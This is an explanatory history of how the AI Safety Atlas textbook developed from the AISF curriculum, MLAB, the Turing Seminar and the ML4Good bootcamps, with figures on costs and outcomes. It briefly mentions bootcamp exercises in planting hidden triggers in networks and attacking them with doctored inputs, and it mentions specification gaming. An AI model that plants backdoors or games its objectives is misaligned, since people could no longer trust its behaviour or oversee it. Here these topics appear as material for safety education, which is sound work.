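# How the AI Safety Atlas grew out of the Turing Seminar and the ML4Good bootcamps

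## The borrowed curriculum and the French group that taught it

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an organisation in Paris, publishes it. *AI Safety Atlas* (2024) lists Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie), Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet as its authors. In September 2025 the book had nine chapters. It starts with what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and which strategies might help, then covers governance and model testing, and ends with four chapters on technical problems.

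The book began as teaching material. From 2022, Segerie and colleagues at EffiSciences, a French non-profit, ran a university course (the Turing Seminar) and a ten-day bootcamp (ML4Good). Looking back on the group's first year in mid-2023, Dana, Segerie and Berthet described the seminar as an adaptation of a reading course from Cambridge, England, now known as AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). They described the bootcamp as a condensed mixture of that course and MLAB, a programming course in Berkeley, California.

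### How the AISF curriculum teaches

Until 2023, AISF was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, or AGISF. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Richard Ngo compiled the curriculum. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organisers introduced him as a member of OpenAI's governance team who had earlier been a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team.

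The course uses other people's work instead of a textbook. In the 2022 version, which Ngo set out in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, each week has a theme, a few paragraphs of introduction and a list of links to papers, blog posts, book chapters and some videos. Most links come with an estimate of how many minutes the piece takes to read in depth. Ngo tells participants to set aside about two hours for the core readings and one exercise. They then meet for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, which the organisers match by how much people already know about machine learning and safety. A facilitator who knows the field leads the discussion and answers questions. This part of the course lasts eight weeks, the first of which is an optional introduction to machine learning. Participants then have several weeks for a project of their own.

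Week 2 of that version, on why an AI system might end up with goals its makers did not intend, gives a fair idea of the format. Participants start with a blog post on specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as literally written but not as intended (15 minutes). They then read most of a research paper on goal misgeneralisation, where a system trained on the right objective still learns to pursue a different one (25 minutes), a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* (25 minutes), and three sections of a paper by Ngo (25 minutes). The readings take an hour and a half in total, and four sets of authors wrote them for different audiences over eight years. In one exercise, participants explain why the systems in the blog post do not count as examples of goal misgeneralisation, so they have to work out for themselves how the first two readings are related.

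The person who designs such a course is therefore mainly a curator. Ngo chose the pieces, put them in order and wrote the passages that connect them, but left most of the explaining to the linked authors. Ngo expected this to leave people confused at times and wrote that "resolving those uncertainties is what the discussion groups are for". The design suits a young field because a curator can quickly swap one link for a newer one, and participants read the research as the researchers wrote it. However, it depends heavily on the discussion groups. Ngo allowed for people reading the list alone, but they have no group to help them with the confusing parts.

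The 2023 version kept the format and added more guidance. A unit that survives online, BlueDot Impact's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, covers how people might supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for any one person to judge. It has seven required resources and twelve optional ones, with a stated time of 1 hour 50 minutes. Most of the required resources carry a note on what to look for, and learners are advised to read one blog post first because it will help them through the paper that follows. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Mitchell Reynolds (2023), who joined the course as a participant in 2021 and returned as a paid facilitator, put the reading for each of the seven main weeks at 80 to 110 minutes, and the whole course at around 30 hours with discussions and the project. These are all advertised times, and the Atlas's writers later complained about how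 long the readings really took.

### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

AISF began as a way to fix problems in a Cambridge reading group on AI safety papers. Newcomers lacked the background to follow the discussions, and many did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Ngo offered to write a structured introduction, and Dewi Erwan of Effective Altruism Cambridge ran the programme around it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time.) After a small trial in early 2021, the organisers opened the course to online applicants, and by their count that summer's round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

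Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer turned independent researcher, started running the AI safety courses in 2021 and planned to continue doing research alongside them. In *Jamie Bernardi*, a piece for a Cambridge college magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalled that demand for the courses soon crowded out the research. Bernardi had needed four years to reach the front of the field and thought others should have a faster way in. In August 2022, Bernardi, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact to run the courses, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact said it had become a separate organisation because the team wanted to work only on courses.

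EffiSciences was seven months old by then. It began using the curriculum under the old name, so its early documents refer to AGISF.

The borrowed course has since become much larger than anything built on it in France. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026, though these figures include its courses on AI governance and biosecurity. Other groups run their own versions. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with small facilitated sections, much like the original, but it assigns no work between meetings.

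### MLAB

Ngo's curriculum did not try to teach programming, and Ngo sent people who wanted practical skills elsewhere. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was for people who wanted those skills. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, held the first round in Berkeley in January 2022. According to the two organisations' *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed the curriculum.

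Participants learned by building things. In the first week they wrote an image-recognition network layer by layer, along with a small copy of PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers build neural networks. In the second they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, the same way. The third covered training across many processors, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* puts the workload at about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and readings. Shlegeris argued that people learn much faster from small exercises with quick feedback than from reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones.

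Twenty-eight people took part in the first round, and some were surprised at how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. This was deliberate, because Shlegeris thought alignment research on machine learning systems needed much the same skills as any other work on them. AISF had the opposite gap, since someone could finish it able to discuss goal misgeneralisation without ever having trained a network. ML4Good combined the two in ten days, with coding for most of each day and a summary of AGISF or a talk in the evening.

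### EffiSciences

EffiSciences started in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century. It chose to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees across all three areas, so the AI safety unit that set out to get its subject into France's leading schools was very small.

The group based its plan on a comparison with AI ethics. Dana and colleagues observed that AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so a professor could easily teach it and find support for research on it. They believed the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could win the same approval. Students would then no longer have to choose between an academic career and work on AI safety, a choice that made the field hard to enter. They also thought France had many talented people who had never come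 across the arguments about the most dangerous risks. The group focused on introducing students to those arguments and giving them technical training, and planned to leave most of the work of turning research into policy to others.

By its own count, the unit reached 700 students in its first year. Dana and colleagues acknowledged that some of its efforts went badly. Talks reached 250 students, about ten of whom stayed in contact. Two hackathons on a technical safety problem cost around €12,000, which the organisers decided was too much for the result. They also thought the students would have done better discussing the risks than writing PyTorch code.

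The failure most relevant to the Atlas was the Lovelace programme, which EffiSciences launched in November 2022 with four self-study groups of five students each. Most of the members had already been through a bootcamp. The groups chose their own projects and could ask for help, but didn't. Those that met remotely had trouble finding times and soon stopped meeting, and some students gave up once they were on their own. For anyone who wanted to try again, Dana and colleagues recommended a format close to AISF's, with a list of what to read or do each week, weekly meetings and a mentor at least every three weeks. Four groups are thin evidence, but EffiSciences had now seen motivated students struggle without a curriculum.

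### The schools, and why accreditation mattered

EffiSciences taught its accredited course at ENS Ulm, on the rue d'Ulm in central Paris, and ENS Paris-Saclay, on the Saclay plateau south-west of the city. An ENS (École normale supérieure) is a selective French school that trains researchers and teachers. The MVA (Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage, or "mathematics, vision, learning") is a master's programme in machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay.

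Dana and colleagues call the MVA the most prestigious AI programme in France, and place the schools where they taught among the country's top three universities in one passage and its top four in another. CeSIA calls ENS Ulm the most prestigious in France for mathematics and computer science. The organisers had a course to promote, which gave them a reason to rank the schools highly. The exact ranking hardly matters for their plan, which depends on who the students are. Dana and colleagues expected many of them, especially those on the MVA, to become leading AI researchers.

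An accredited course counts towards a degree, so the school has to accept the subject as fit for its students. EffiSciences wanted this acceptance. Dana and colleagues wrote that the seminar had not been a very efficient way to get people into the field, and that its value lay largely in the credibility it gave them and in their relations with the universities. They also took it as proof that a topic such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, was mature enough to teach. That inference seems a little quick, since a school can let a small group of enthusiasts run an elective without judging whether the science is mature. Still, a group that wants professors to take its subject seriously is better off with a course in the catalogue than with another evening talk. Getting one may not be very hard. Dana and colleagues advised groups elsewhere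 that had a capable teacher to send a couple of emails and ask.

CeSIA says its courses at ENS Ulm and on the MVA were the first and only accredited AI safety courses in France. In a CV, Segerie also claims the first in the European Union on the safety of general-purpose AI. Both claims come from the people who ran the course.

### The authors

Segerie was a student on the MVA in 2020–21 and returned to teach on it soon afterwards. In between, Segerie spent a year as chief technology officer of a start-up that tried to build a search engine for semi-automated literature reviews, but the technology, Segerie writes, was not ready. Segerie helped teach both of the borrowed programmes, as a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley and, according to the textbook team's 2024 funding proposal on the grant platform Manifund, as the facilitator of an AISF group in Switzerland. Segerie headed the AI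 safety unit at EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024 and has been executive director of CeSIA since 2024.

The team's later Manifund proposal, *AI Safety Atlas*, calls Markov Grey the primary author. Grey had written scripts for the YouTube channel Rational Animations and explanations for the website AI Safety Info, and had participated in or facilitated five AISF cohorts, but did not come from the French courses. Jeanne Salle taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm and organised a weekly reading group on AI safety. Charles Martinet, the fourth author, is CeSIA's head of policy.

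## The Turing Seminar and the ML4Good bootcamps

EffiSciences started the Turing Seminar and the ML4Good bootcamp in 2022, and Segerie designed both. The Turing Seminar was a university lecture course that students took for credit alongside the rest of their degree. At ML4Good, about twenty people lived in a rented house for ten days, learning to program neural networks and talking about AI risk.

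### The seminar and its one-day version

The seminar consisted of ten two-hour sessions. Segerie made the slides, which Dana and colleagues count at about 1,001. He taught the seminar on the MVA under the title "Turing Seminar – An introduction to AGI Safety".

The lectures began with what the best AI systems of the day could do, then covered threat models, which are accounts of how such systems might cause serious harm. The course ended with interpretability, both for networks that process images and for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

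AISF participants read at home and then discussed the readings with a facilitator. In Paris, a lecturer explained the subject from beginning to end, so Segerie had to work out how the papers fitted together. Ngo's course had largely left that to the participants. The textbook could later build on Segerie's work.

Dana and colleagues became convinced that even an academic course has to be very interactive, because students can lose attention over twenty hours of slides. They recommended exercises at the end of each part of a lesson and, in some sessions, ten minutes for students to discuss a question among themselves. They also worked with other researchers to propose an AI safety exam for those researchers' courses. Segerie assessed technical safety projects by students in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning.

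EffiSciences also condensed the seminar into a single "training day", which it held three times for 45 students in total. The training day left out much of the technical detail. It covered why AI safety matters, gave examples of problems and possible solutions, and included many exercises. The only expense was about €100 for food, though the talks took time to prepare. Dana and colleagues thought the day was a cheap way to learn a lot and a good way to select participants for ML4Good. Such selection could affect the bootcamp's results.

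### The bootcamp

An ML4Good camp had two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees, and usually took place in a lodge in the countryside. An early French brochure, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, advertises nine days, but its programme covers ten, including a "day 0" for installing software and having a barbecue. Applicants needed to be very motivated, to have written a little code and to have at least a year of higher education that included mathematics. The organisers told anyone unsure about the coding to apply anyway. The camp was free, and the organisers could help with travel.

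The brochure's programme is mostly code for the first six days:

- On day 1, participants learned PyTorch and built ResNet, an image-recognition network, from scratch.
- On day 2, they wrote several optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network during training). They then attacked networks with doctored inputs and planted hidden triggers in them.
- On day 3, they built GPT-2, and on day 4 they experimented on language models.
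- Day 5 was reinforcement learning, with the afternoon free.
- Day 6 was interpretability, including ways to picture what parts of an image network respond to.

Participants spent day 7 on the AI safety literature and on arguments about which research agendas were worth pursuing. They chose a project on day 8 and worked on it until the end of the bootcamp.

MLAB had taken three weeks to cover similar material. Dana and colleagues estimate that participants programmed for about seven hours a day in the early part of the camp. With one afternoon off, that comes to nearly 40 hours, about twice the length of the whole seminar. The AISF material had to fit into the evenings, along with talks on the safety literature and presentations by machine learning researchers.

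That is demanding for people who have been coding since the morning. In *Experience Report*, a participant in a March 2024 British camp recommended the programme but wrote that the later sessions each day often became less productive. If the first French camps were similar, this probably affected the safety material most.

The organisers kept the camp short because they believed most of its value came from "kickstarting" people, meaning getting them to see that they could be doing useful work within two years. Further technical training could come afterwards, in study groups and hackathons. The plan was reasonable, but it depended on that follow-up, and the Lovelace study groups, which mostly took in people from the camps, fell apart.

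### The results EffiSciences reported in 2023

In its first year, EffiSciences taught the seminar three times to a total of 40 students. By mid-2023, five of them were looking for further training, and two students were going to teach the course the following year. The two French bootcamps had 36 participants, and Dana and colleagues counted 16 of them (44%) as highly involved in AI safety, compared with 13% for the seminar. They called ML4Good their best programme so far.

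This is weak evidence that the bootcamp was the better way to teach. Seminar students had picked an elective that counted towards their degree, while bootcamp participants had applied to spend ten days on AI safety, and the organisers were looking for motivated people. Dana and colleagues advised other groups that most of their impact would come from a very few people, recognisable in advance as exceptionally bright or motivated. If that is right, a camp that selects such people will have a high success rate even if the ten days do little for them. To separate the effect of selection from that of teaching, EffiSciences would have had to follow similar people who did not attend, and its figures include no such group.

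"Highly involved" is also a broad category. Dana and colleagues used "highly engaged" for anyone who was convinced of the problem and working on it in some way. That could mean an internship or a policy job, but also studying or writing blog posts.

The organisers knew that some of these people would have found the field without them, and tried to correct for this with a measure called the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". It is an estimate of how much additional AI safety work people would do in the coming months because of a programme, expressed in full-time workers. For example, a participant who works on AI safety full-time, but would have done so half-time without the camp, adds 0.5.

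For the bootcamps, EffiSciences estimated 7.4 over two events, or 3.7 per event. Dana and colleagues describe this as 3.7 new full-time people starting work on AI safety after each camp, which is a little misleading. Each camp produced eight highly involved people on average. If the 7.4 comes from them, each was giving AI safety, on average, a bit less than half a working week more than they otherwise would have.

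The 7.4 is an informed guess, and the decimal place makes it look more exact than it is. Someone at EffiSciences had to guess what each participant would have done without the camp, and then predict what they would do in the months ahead. The people guessing had run the camps, and they were raising money in the same post. Across all its activities, the group counted 43 highly engaged people doing the work of 23 full-time staff, and this total appears to include its own founders and volunteers. The estimates also leave out the camps that EffiSciences helped other groups run, which could make them too low. The measure is still better than a headcount, because it tries to account for what participants would have done anyway.

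The two camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €32,000 in total, which is €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The group's two hackathons cost €12,000, and Dana and colleagues counted only three highly involved people among the 150 students, or €4,000 for each.

The organisers said the seminar had a weak record at engaging people partly because many of the best students wanted an internship in France and could not find one in AI safety. The group therefore planned to offer internships itself and had already taken on one research intern.

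They valued the seminar for the standing it could give them with universities. Headcounts can't measure this, but there is some later evidence that the seminar did give them that standing. By late 2024, CeSIA was contributing to an online course with ENS Paris-Saclay and holding many of its weekly events at ENS Ulm.

### Was it the first accredited course of its kind?

In a 2026 CV, Segerie claims the EU's first such course and writes that "virtually no European university" offered this training at the time. AI-Phi, which hosted a talk by Segerie, repeats the claim in its speaker biography, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this adds little evidence.

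CeSIA, which Segerie directs, was less sure in late 2024. It had no doubts about the claim to be first in France, but it added a question mark to the claim for continental Europe and asked in a footnote whether the same might be true of the European Union.

EffiSciences had taught its own course three times before an obvious rival, the University of Tartu's *Special Course in Machine Learning*, held its first seminar on 13 September 2023. The Tartu course took students in Estonia through the AISF curriculum in ten weekly seminars, followed by four weeks of projects. Students needed 70 points out of 100 to pass, which they earned by preparing, attending and participating.

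Still, an earlier course could easily have escaped notice. The Tartu course needed only a public reading list, a weekly video call and a lecturer willing to run it. AISF had been open to online applicants since 2021, and a lecturer at any of the EU's many universities could have done the same without anyone in Paris hearing about it. The claim also depends on the words "general-purpose AI", which would exclude older courses on making machine learning reliable or fair. It may well be true, but Segerie and CeSIA offer no survey of European universities to support it, so CeSIA's question marks are justified.

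### How both programmes grew

The seminar has grown steadily but is still a local course. According to the AI Safety Atlas's *Impact* page, about 100 students a year take it at the two ENS schools, up from 40 in the first year. The figures are round, and the page exists to show how many people use the textbook.

ML4Good spread much further. A group in Lausanne that had grown out of the first French camp ran its own camp in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped set up another in Germany. It offered teachers, programming notebooks and advice to anyone who wanted to copy the format. By spring 2025, ML4Good (2025) listed camps in France, Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. CeSIA credits the Brazilian camp of July 2024 with starting or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America.

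The organisers' counts of ML4Good camps vary with the date. The total is six on Segerie's home page, more than 10 according to CeSIA in late 2024, 15 in AI-Phi's biography, and more than 20 on Segerie's CV. The last figure is probably too low now, because ML4Good planned 12 camps for 2025 and announced at least ten more for 2026. If they all went ahead, the total should be above 30.

A programme of that size needed its own staff. In late 2024, CeSIA announced that a dedicated organisation would take over ML4Good and run ten camps a year, with Nia Gardner as executive director. Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme, and the funder Open Philanthropy both helped fund ML4Good. According to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), it recommended £114,504 in January 2025, after earlier support in May 2024. Good Ventures lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years.

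In a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, said an average camp cost about €30,000 for around 20 people, or €1,500 each. Most of that paid for teachers, assistants and other staff, and the venue was the next largest expense. Oliveira thought the camps had probably cost more before ML4Good had full-time staff. But by the 2023 figures they cost less, since €900 each for 18 people is about €16,000 a camp. Oliveira had not been there at the start, and EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers, which may explain the difference.

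Getting in had become much harder. Each round drew 130 to 150 applications, from which the staff interviewed about 40 people and chose about 20. They had added the interview because applicants could now use language models to fake motivation on a written form. They gave more weight to plans and intentions than to technical background. This is a sensible way to fill a camp, but it makes the old selection problem worse, because when the organisers accept one applicant in seven and choose mainly for commitment, many alumni will go on to work in AI safety whatever happens at the camp.

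In newer results, Segerie reports that 98% of participants recommend ML4Good, and that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through it and CeSIA. The 98% figure measures how much people liked the camp. The claim about careers is very strong, because twenty camps of 20 people make 400 alumni, so "hundreds" would mean that roughly half of them changed career, unless CeSIA's other programmes account for a large share.

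The camp was originally for students, but ML4Good began to recruit working professionals because its board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner and wanted people who could contribute straight away. In July 2025, ML4Good held its first governance camp, which still lasted ten days and required no technical knowledge. About 40% of its curriculum came from the technical camp.

By 2026 a standard camp lasted eight days, and applicants chose between a technical track and a track on governance and strategy. For the spring camps in Europe, Canada and South Africa, ML4Good asked for 10 to 20 hours of preparation and especially wanted professionals who could start work on AI safety soon. ML4Good (2026) then announced four camps in the UK and France for September and October. The camps still had about 20 people per group and free tuition, food and lodging.

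The governance track now differs greatly from the coding camp of 2022. In *Experience report*, a project manager with no machine learning background describes a week in Lyon in May 2026. The teachers explained how developers train and test language models, but participants did more reading than building. They spent much of the time on forecasts of AI progress, European and American AI law, and arguments about which policies would help. This participant spent the last day and a half, which was set aside for a project, working on fellowship applications and starting to write the account. The participant left able to follow technical papers and recommended the camp to mid-career people, but thought it was probably too broad for anyone already set on alignment research.

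## How lecture notes became chapters

The text of the Atlas began partly outside the French courses. In 2022, during his first AISF group, Markov Grey wrote a one-page summary of every paper and blog post on the syllabus so that people who fell behind could still follow the course. Other AISF groups informally shared the Google Doc containing these summaries. The textbook team called them "one of the initial sparks" for the project in their 2024 Manifund proposal.

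In Paris, Segerie wrote up sessions from an AISF course held in March 2023. Sources differ on whether the course took place at ENS Ulm or ENS Paris-Saclay, and Segerie taught at both. His account of the 16 March session, *AGISF Week 4*, lists ENS Ulm as the location.

Grey and Segerie both wrote for people who would not read the originals. Grey summarised one reading at a time, while Segerie tried to combine a week's readings into a single argument, which is closer to a textbook chapter.

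### From drafts to a named book

Later in 2023, EffiSciences collected its drafts in a document called AISF Express, arranged by the weeks of the AISF curriculum. On 20 October 2023, Grey started a series on LessWrong, *AI Safety 101*, which he described as a complete introduction to AI safety, still in progress. It grew to six posts. Grey and Segerie co-wrote the one on capabilities, Grey wrote one on reward misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), and Segerie wrote the other four. Forum readers left 13 comments in all, and three of the posts got none. Most of the useful feedback probably came from students and commenters on the Google Docs.

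The team then decided to build a website inspired by Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles. They also wanted academics to be able to cite the work, which is hard with a series of blog posts. In an update on the Manifund page, Grey reported that only three chapters still needed work before going online. Segerie added underneath that the book had "a much better name now", the AI Safety Atlas.

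The earliest dated public use of the name appears to be at a tutorial on 14 October 2024 at Sorbonne University in Paris, where CeSIA presented the first chapters of "a new textbook". The four talks covered human-level AI, risks, solutions and governance, in the same order as the first four chapters today. By early 2025 the book had all nine chapters.

CeSIA now also uses the Atlas name for earlier material. Its *AI Safety Courses* lists the first ML4Good camp among past courses "using Atlas materials", although that camp was in 2022, before the March 2023 lectures. The label is more accurate for a group in Gothenburg, which tried out the drafts before they were called the Atlas.

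### What happened to the AISF weeks

The first column of the table lists the units in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*. It also represents AISF Express, which used the same weeks.

| AISF unit and AISF Express week | AI Safety 101 post | Atlas chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Introduction to machine learning | None | None |
| 1. Artificial general intelligence | Capabilities | 1. Capabilities |
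| 2. Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | Reward misspecification | 6. Specification |
| 3. Goal misgeneralisation | None | 7. Generalization |
| 4. Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Task decomposition | 8. Scalable Oversight |
| 5. Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Debate; unrestricted adversarial training | 8. Scalable Oversight (debate only) |
| 6. Interpretability | None | 9. Interpretability |
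| 7. Governance | None; AISF Express left it to BlueDot's course | 4. Governance |
| 8. Agent foundations | None, though there was a draft in 2023 | None |
| 9. Careers and projects | None | None |
| No unit | None | 2. Risks |
| No unit | Strategies landscape | 3. Strategies |
| No unit | None | 5. Evaluations |

The technical half of the Atlas still follows AISF closely. Chapters 6 to 9 cover AISF's weeks 2 to 6 in the same order, with the two weeks on oversight merged into one chapter. Some of the LessWrong posts kept AISF's week numbers. Segerie's post on debate is "Chapter 5.1" because AISF taught debate in week 5, while chapter 5 of the Atlas is about evaluations.

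AISF was one of several sources. For the chapter on goal misgeneralisation, the 2024 proposal cites three lectures by the researcher Evan Hubinger at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. It cites three more of his lectures for evaluations and a detailed guide by Neel Nanda for interpretability.

Most of the team's additions are in the first half. The Turing Seminar's lectures on threat models were a forerunner of the Risks chapter, but the chapter covers much more than alignment. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, and systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, that can arise even if every system does what its makers intended. The Strategies chapter uses the same three categories for possible remedies. The chapter on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave) is next to the one on governance because a test result can trigger a rule, such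 as one that stops a company from releasing a model.

The borrowed course, AISF's 2023 alignment curriculum, was mostly about getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, but much of the Atlas's first five chapters is about other problems.

Governance moved the furthest. In 2023 the French group left the subject to BlueDot's course. In the 2024 proposal it was the last of ten planned chapters, and it eventually became chapter 4. CeSIA, founded in March 2024, was by then advising on French and European AI policy, and Martinet, its head of policy, gave the governance talk at the Sorbonne tutorial. This policy work probably explains why the chapter moved up, though the Atlas gives no reason.

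Agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for something to be an agent with goals, became a lower priority between 2024 and 2025. The field draws on decision theory and logic. In early 2023 AISF offered it as an alternative to the governance week, according to Reynolds' summary. The French group had a draft that year, and the 2024 plan included a full chapter. In the 2025 Manifund proposal, however, it is a new chapter that the team would write only with the largest of four possible budgets, after new chapters on cooperation between AI systems and on cybersecurity.

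The finished oversight chapter also has no section on unrestricted adversarial training, which means training a system on any input an opponent can think of that might make it fail. Segerie had written a separate post on it, and the 2024 plan listed adversarial training under oversight.

### One lecture, from classroom to chapter

The session of 16 March 2023, on scalable oversight, shows how this editing changed a single text. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for one person to evaluate. Developers train AI systems on feedback, and if the people giving it can't tell a good answer from a bad one, they may reward the wrong behaviour.

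Segerie stayed close to the course he borrowed from BlueDot Impact. He defined scalable oversight in the same words as its *Unit 4* and covered six of the unit's seven required resources, leaving out an introductory video. He gave "sandwiching" more weight than BlueDot did, opening with it even though BlueDot told learners not to worry much about it at that stage.

Sandwiching is a way to test an oversight method before AI systems surpass every human expert. Researchers pick a subject in which the model knows more than non-experts but less than specialists. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, and the specialists check how well they did. In the experiment Segerie describes, the non-experts generally succeeded but were very confident about some false answers.

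He then turned to task decomposition, breaking a hard task into small pieces, and explained it with a question about supersymmetry, a theory in physics. Segerie could not answer it in 15 minutes. Could he do it with 100 assistants who each had 15 minutes to research part of the question? What if each of them had another 100 assistants? That would add 10,000 more people. This approach is called iterated amplification, and it works only if people can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from people who don't understand the whole problem.

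A team of 10,000 is slow and expensive. The researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed a second step, distillation, in which a new model learns to give the team's answers directly. People then use the new model as their assistant and repeat the process. Segerie's example was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It searches through possible moves to find a better one than its network would pick on its own (amplification), and the network then learns to pick that move without the search (distillation). He called the procedure a template, not an algorithm, and used his examples to show different ways of filling it in. He wrote that it works only if both steps keep the system aligned.

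The rest of the write-up covers language models. OpenAI had used a model to summarise a book in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Other researchers had got better answers by prompting models to reason step by step. Segerie ended with process supervision, which rewards each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer.

The LessWrong version includes material that cannot have been in the lecture. Segerie discusses OpenAI's mathematics experiment on process supervision, published in May 2023, and mentions its Superalignment team, announced that July. The text was therefore revised, and finished at least three and a half months after the class.

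It is also openly personal. Segerie warned readers that his summary was "not purely agnostic" and included a section called "My opinion". He thought the question of whether task decomposition could handle any task was still open, but his intuition was that it could not if all the workers had the same background knowledge. He gave three reasons:

- Some work has to happen in sequence. Even sorting a list takes a minimum number of steps, one after another, however many people help.
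- In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large online team, which had strong players to advise it.
- GPT-2 would probably still lose to the larger GPT-3, even with the best step-by-step prompting.

The chess game is the weakest of these, because the online team voted on each move, which pools opinions about the whole problem instead of splitting it up as decomposition does. The GPT-2 comparison is more relevant, but Segerie offered it only as a guess. He still thought decomposition would be useful for checking the work of systems at about human level.

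Other parts came from his own experience of learning and teaching. He included an example about a person and ChatGPT taking turns improving each other. He called it subjective but kept it because it had helped some students.

The Atlas version, Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 08*, is dated 1 July 2024 and lists Grey as first author. Its six sections cover oversight, task decomposition, process oversight, iterated amplification, debate, and weak-to-strong generalisation. The last is about whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform it.

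The new order makes more sense. The chapter first explains why checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The later methods depend on this idea, but the write-up has no section on it. Sandwiching moves from the start to the end, so readers learn about the oversight methods before they learn how to test them. Process supervision now comes before amplification. Procedure cloning, in which a model copies how an expert reached a decision as well as the decision itself, was a "bonus" in the write-up and is now one of two main examples in its section.

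The chapter's material on debate, in which AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, comes from Segerie's separate post on AISF's week 5. With debate included, the chapter replaces most of two AISF weeks. Reynolds lists about 200 minutes of reading for those weeks, while Grey and Segerie estimate 85 minutes for the chapter. Part of the difference is because the chapter leaves out adversarial training.

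The chapter drops Segerie's opinion section. In the introduction, the authors write "we" instead of "I" and promise to examine the assumptions behind debate, without saying whether they believe them. This suits a book that other people teach from, although Segerie's doubts about decomposition gave students something definite to argue with.

The two versions also share contributors. Segerie thanked Jeanne Salle, Grey, Amaury Lorin and Clément Dumas for comments on the post. Grey later co-wrote the chapter, and the other three are among the 13 people named in its acknowledgements. The 13 also include Josh Thorsteinson, who wrote on Manifund that the Atlas was the right choice for his group's course in Vancouver.

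### How the team makes a chapter

In 2023, Segerie left the Google Doc behind his write-up open for anyone to comment on. The team later built the website around this practice. They write in Google Docs, where reviewers can comment line by line, and then export the text to the site, where students see a clean version. This lets them add a correction or a new paper without rebuilding the page. By early 2025, the team had also automated the conversion from the website to LaTeX, a typesetting system widely used for scientific papers.

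Some of the content comes from other websites. When a reader holds the cursor over a technical term, the site shows a definition from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website Grey used to write for. Charts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, update as people change their predictions, so a paragraph written about last year's forecast can end up next to a chart that no longer matches it.

Most chapters also have a facilitation guide with questions for group discussion. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the book was in development, wrote that the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting" in preparing classes. The Atlas team kept AISF's group discussions even though it had written a text meant to need less clarification.

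The site also has audio of mixed quality. Chapter 8 comes with an AI-generated recording and a list of its known errors. According to the list, the recording explains sandwiching "extremely poorly" and is sloppy after the 22nd minute. A student who only listens would do better to skip it.

From 2025 the team also used AI for research, because students wanted more connections between ideas and the team could not keep up with new publications. They used software that analyses hundreds of papers, blog posts, podcast transcripts, policy reports and course materials at once. As of early 2025, they had used it only for the Evaluations chapter and parts of Risks.

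The older chapters relied on fewer sources. The team admitted that the Generalization chapter drew mainly on a few papers from DeepMind and MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley. They estimated that upgrading one section properly would take at least 20 hours. Each chapter has three to five sections, so a whole chapter would take at least 60 to 100 hours.

Alejandro Acelas was planning to use the Risks material at a bootcamp. At Segerie's suggestion, he watched a talk on it, and he objected to how the speaker described two biosecurity studies. In one study, language models had given students plans for obtaining a deadly pathogen, but Acelas pointed out that the plans contained many critical errors and would not have worked. Segerie encouraged him to post the criticism publicly, and he is thanked for feedback in the written version of the chapter.

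### The two papers of 2025

That written version also exists as a paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which Grey and Segerie (2025) describe as chapter 2 of the Atlas. Its sections are numbered 2.1 to 2.8, its opening refers to "the previous chapter", and notes under some figures direct readers to interactive versions on the website. Its reference list contains only the Atlas's Risks chapter because the other sources are linked in the text.

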